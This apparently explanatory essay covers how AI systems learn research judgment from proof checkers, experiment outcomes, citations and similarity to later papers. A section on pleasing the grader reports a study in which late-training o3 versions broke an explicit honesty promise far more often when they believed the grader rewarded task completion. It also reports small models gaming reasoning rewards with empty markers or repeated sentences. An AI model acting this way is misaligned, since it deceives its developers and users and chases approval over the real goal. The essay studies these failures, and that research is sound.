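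A machine might choose better than people even if research outcomes are hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas have an advantage when the cues are weak, because they can detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. But building such a formula requires a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, and conditions that don't change so fast that the formula goes out of date.

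## What AI systems learn from substitute signals in research

In mathematics, a program can check a proof about as reliably as it can score a game. Most other research has no such program, so researchers have trained AI systems on substitutes, such as citation counts and the results of published experiments. The systems became better at predicting these signals. How much research judgment they acquired depends on what the signals measure.

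### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. One command rewrites the numbers as 2m and 2n, which leaves showing that 2m + 2n is twice some whole number. A second command supplies m + n as that number, and a third does the arithmetic. After each command, Lean displays what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small core program checks the finished proof against the rules of logic.

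Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a one-player game in which the position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a command, and the player wins by clearing the list. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind used this resemblance to train AlphaProof. Its network suggests commands and estimates how far the proof is from completion, and a search modelled on AlphaZero's tries the commands. When the search finds a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the commands in it.

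A Go engine can generate more training data by playing another game, but AlphaProof needed a supply of theorems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. Translation errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by proving or refuting the mistranslated statement. For very hard problems, the system also generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original. The easier variants partly replaced the well-matched opponent that self-play provides.

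DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together earned a silver medallist's score, although they needed days of computing. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation here would have meant solving the wrong problem.

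In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and a Lean version to the next day. Lean confirmed the proof after the models had found it, so the result doesn't show how much they had learned from proof checking.

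In the same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that few people expected. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, and many other results in computer science assumed it. An internal Claude model found the core of the new algorithm without human input. OpenAI published its own refutation with a proof in Lean, which accepts a valid proof however implausible the result seemed beforehand.

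Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. Lean also doesn't measure whether a proof helps anyone understand the subject, and it would accept a clumsy proof as readily as an elegant one. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

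Mathematicians had also judged the questions important, in one case 35 years earlier. The models must have found new ideas to answer them, so they have at least part of a mathematician's judgment. But a system rewarded only for accepted proofs would get no credit for choosing a deep theorem over a dull one, or for proposing a concept or conjecture that made later proofs possible.

### Predicting which idea will work

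Machine learning researchers often have to decide which of several methods to try before they know how well any of them works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned this into a prediction task. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. A language model described each method without giving the results, and the system had to pick the winner from the descriptions.

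Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The trained system was right on 77 percent, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-4.1 before training.

Language models often favor whichever option they see first, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25 percent, while one that guessed once per pair and kept that guess would score 50 percent.

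Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs in groups of five. The majority opinion was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the system on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, luck could explain a lead of seven. Each expert also spent only about nine minutes on a pair, far less than a researcher would spend on a decision about her own project. The result is better evidence that the task is hard for people than that the system has superhuman judgment.

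The most demanding test used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, researchers had implemented 35 new ideas, some from a language model and some from human experts, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and excluded ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The paper doesn't report how often the existing method won, so always picking the same side might also have scored above 50 percent.

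There is better evidence that the system doesn't rely on simple cues. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead it. The researchers also had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized ideas. For the 289 they could test, accuracy averaged 81 percent when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 percent when it pointed to the loser. Such shortcuts may therefore explain some, but not all, of the system's success.

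The system gives no reasons for its choices. Wen and colleagues tried training GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to the right answer, but its accuracy fell to 48 percent, slightly below where it had started. They suspect the explanations were poor because the untrained model had mostly been guessing. The failure shows only that this model could not write useful explanations before it had learned the skill, so it may still be possible to put the judgment into words.

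In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models, with 8 billion weights. They used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Some models learned only to name the winner, while others also had to write out their reasoning. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right, under the same rule of asking in both orders.

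| Model | New pairs of language methods | Pairs from other fields | Wen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to name the winner | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained to reason, coherent reasons | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Trained to reason, often superficial reasons | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 61.1 | 46.0 | – |

The model that did best on both unfamiliar tests often gave superficial reasons. For example, it would prefer an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Another training run rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off a space for its reasoning. The model stopped reasoning and left only the markers. After the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. In these models, answering correctly and giving good reasons were separate skills, and the training mostly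 rewarded correct answers.

The scores in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, are much less impressive than they look. On the language pairs, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders at least 85 percent of the time. If they were as consistent in other fields, guessing would have scored about 43 percent there, not far below the best model's 49 percent. The training and test pairs for language methods came from the same years, so the 77 percent score on those pairs is weaker evidence of foresight than the result on Wen and colleagues' later papers.

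Both studies show that a model can learn from experimental outcomes to compare methods for a given goal, at least in fields close to its training. But the published record leaves out failed ideas that never led to a paper, and the models had no chance to learn whether a better benchmark score was worth having.

AI systems can also run such experiments themselves and read the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants worked with an AI model for eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the speed that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding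 and optimization tasks. The length of task that models complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes, has been doubling every 3.6 months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than the benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths people extrapolate from such benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's.

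### Learning what other researchers value

Citations are one of the few abundant signals about researchers' choice of problem. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They then trained a model, Scientific Judge, to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick a paper, rewarding it when it picked the one with more citations.

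The larger of their two main models improved from 69.7 to 82.7 percent correct on new pairs, and from 71.7 to 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, after the training period. A separate copy trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics, physics and other fields, by about a third to a half as much as the model trained on every field. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so the model wasn't just learning which authors or universities get cited.

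The model trained on citations had therefore learned something general about what researchers value. However, GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6 percent on the first test, practically the same as the trained model. A language model trained on enough text about science may already have learned most of what it could learn from citations about what researchers value.

Abstracts usually report a paper's findings, so Scientific Judge was mostly assessing completed work. Wen and colleagues removed the results from their descriptions for this reason.

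All the signals in this study measure what people like or notice rather than what is true, including the peer-review scores and online attention that Scientific Judge also became better at predicting. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable, or because others keep correcting it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an important paper may get few citations at first. Using such a system widely could make the problem worse. If researchers followed its advice, the topics it recommended would attract more work and more citations, so its predictions would help bring about the results they predicted, much as those of Hogarth's typhoid physician did.

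Tong and colleagues reply with David Hume's idea that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. Citations partly reflect whether other researchers could build on a result, which they usually can't do for long if it is wrong. Young scientists also learn from the opinions of supervisors and referees, and many develop good judgment. But they run experiments too, and so find out when a popular idea fails, a correction that Scientific Judge did not have.

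The researchers then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Thinker read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and Judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea i in a group of G was its share of wins:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σⱼ s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is 1 if Judge picks idea i over idea j and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats six of seven rivals gets a reward of 0.86.

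Three other language models compared the trained Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, and the majority rated the trained Thinker's ideas better 81.5 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced Judge with its version from before citation training, the figure was still 73 percent, so citation training accounted for only 8.5 points of the improvement. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the study shows that Thinker learned to write proposals that language models rate more highly, but not that the proposals would work.

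### Matching what researchers do next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

Citation matching compares reference lists. If a proposal cites 30 papers, a human paper cites 40, and 10 appear in both, they share 10 of 60 distinct papers, an overlap of 17 percent. The benchmark finds the closest human paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each human paper, averages the overlaps in each direction, and combines the two averages. For idea matching, one language model summarizes each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another judges which of these agree, and rarer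 kinds of agreement count for more.

The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, about 16 to 21 percent for citations and 11 to 14 percent for ideas. The models averaged about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. They came much closer to the human papers on problems and motivations than on approaches and research plans. Increasing the number of proposals to match the human papers didn't close the gap.

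Part of the shortfall may come from missing information rather than poor judgment. A researcher writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and models that had appeared since January, but the models had to work from literature that ended in 2025. This can't explain the whole shortfall, because four of the six models came out in 2026 and might have seen some of the human papers in training, yet they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models did.

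Expert ratings of the same documents can help show whether matching a community measures judgment. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. The benchmark had rated half of the proposals as similar to a paper and half of the papers as similar to a proposal. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Document | Overall rating | Expected success |
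|---|---|---|
| AI proposal with a human counterpart | 39 | 54 |
| AI proposal without one | 38 | 47 |
| Human paper with an AI counterpart | 50 | 69 |
| Human paper without one | 49 | 72 |

Having a counterpart made almost no difference to the overall rating. Reviewers thought the matching AI proposals were somewhat more likely to succeed than the others, but the matching human papers slightly less likely. Comparing the models gives even less reason to use matching as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

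Go engines also give reason to doubt that agreement with experts is a good measure of judgment. A test that scored networks by how often they matched professionals' moves would have ranked AlphaGo Zero's network below one trained on human games, although AlphaGo Zero's predicted winners more accurately.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that low matching reflects a lack of research taste, because the AI proposals without a human counterpart seemed least likely to succeed. Their reviewers' ratings do suggest that the AI proposals were weaker on average, but the reviewers identified 86 percent of them as AI-written, which may have affected the scores. The human papers also described completed, published work, so they would naturally look more likely to succeed.

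METR's November 2026 tests support the same conclusion as these reviews without relying on matching. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. The researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks were judged against human opinion, but the researchers had good reason to assess the designs carefully because they were meant to use them.

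### Learning to please the grader

A system trained on a score may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the purpose behind the score. This is hard to detect because both goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

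They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If a model's code followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers measured this as

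Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

R is how often the model's code has feature f, and logit R is the logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The method was tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party the model had been trained to please every time.

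Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and completing a task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. It broke the promise 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. The corresponding rates for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. By the same formula, Δ rises from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the model's beliefs about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of 2 early in training and 68 later.

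The size of the trend varied from test to test, and the results may not apply to models that have had safety training. The invented documents could also have affected the models in unintended ways. Both sets made the earlier version more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Still, versions from later in training sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests, while the balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

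Game results don't pose this risk in the same way. The rules determine who won, and an engine can normally win only by playing well. KataGo's first attacker did exploit a scoring loophole, but a simple rule closed it. A research system's grader may be a person, another model or a set of tests, with weaknesses that nobody has listed. For example, Scientific Thinker learned entirely from another model's preferences. Its ideas may have become better or only closer to what such models prefer, and we can't tell which from further comparisons by language models.

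### Outcomes and human verdicts

Each of these signals has a rough counterpart among the ways of training or testing a Go engine.

| Signal in research | What decides the label | Counterpart in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | the rules of logic | the result of a self-play game |
| Automatically scored tasks | a measurement that the system can repeat | the result of a game under scoring rules that may have loopholes |
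| Published experiments | results of experiments that people chose | the winners of games between people |
| Citations and review scores | other researchers' attention and opinions | commentators' opinions of a move |
| Similarity to later papers | what other researchers chose to do | agreement with a professional's move |

AlphaProof is the clearest case of a skill learned from outcomes. It made millions of its own attempts, which Lean checked without relying on human judgment. Many of the gains on automatically scored tasks also come from trial and error, since developers can train models on coding problems whose solutions a program can test.

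The systems that forecast experiments also learned from outcomes, but the experiments were other people's. When AlphaGo's value network memorised human games, DeepMind could generate new ones through self-play, but Wen and colleagues had no comparable source of new experiments. At 103 hours each, carrying out 6,000 new ideas would take one person about 300 years of full-time work. In machine learning, AI systems that run their own experiments could greatly reduce that time.

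Scientific Judge learned to predict human verdicts, and IdeaTaste measures agreement with human choices. A system could do well on both by imitating researchers, including their mistakes. But these are the only two signals in the table that directly concern which problems to work on.
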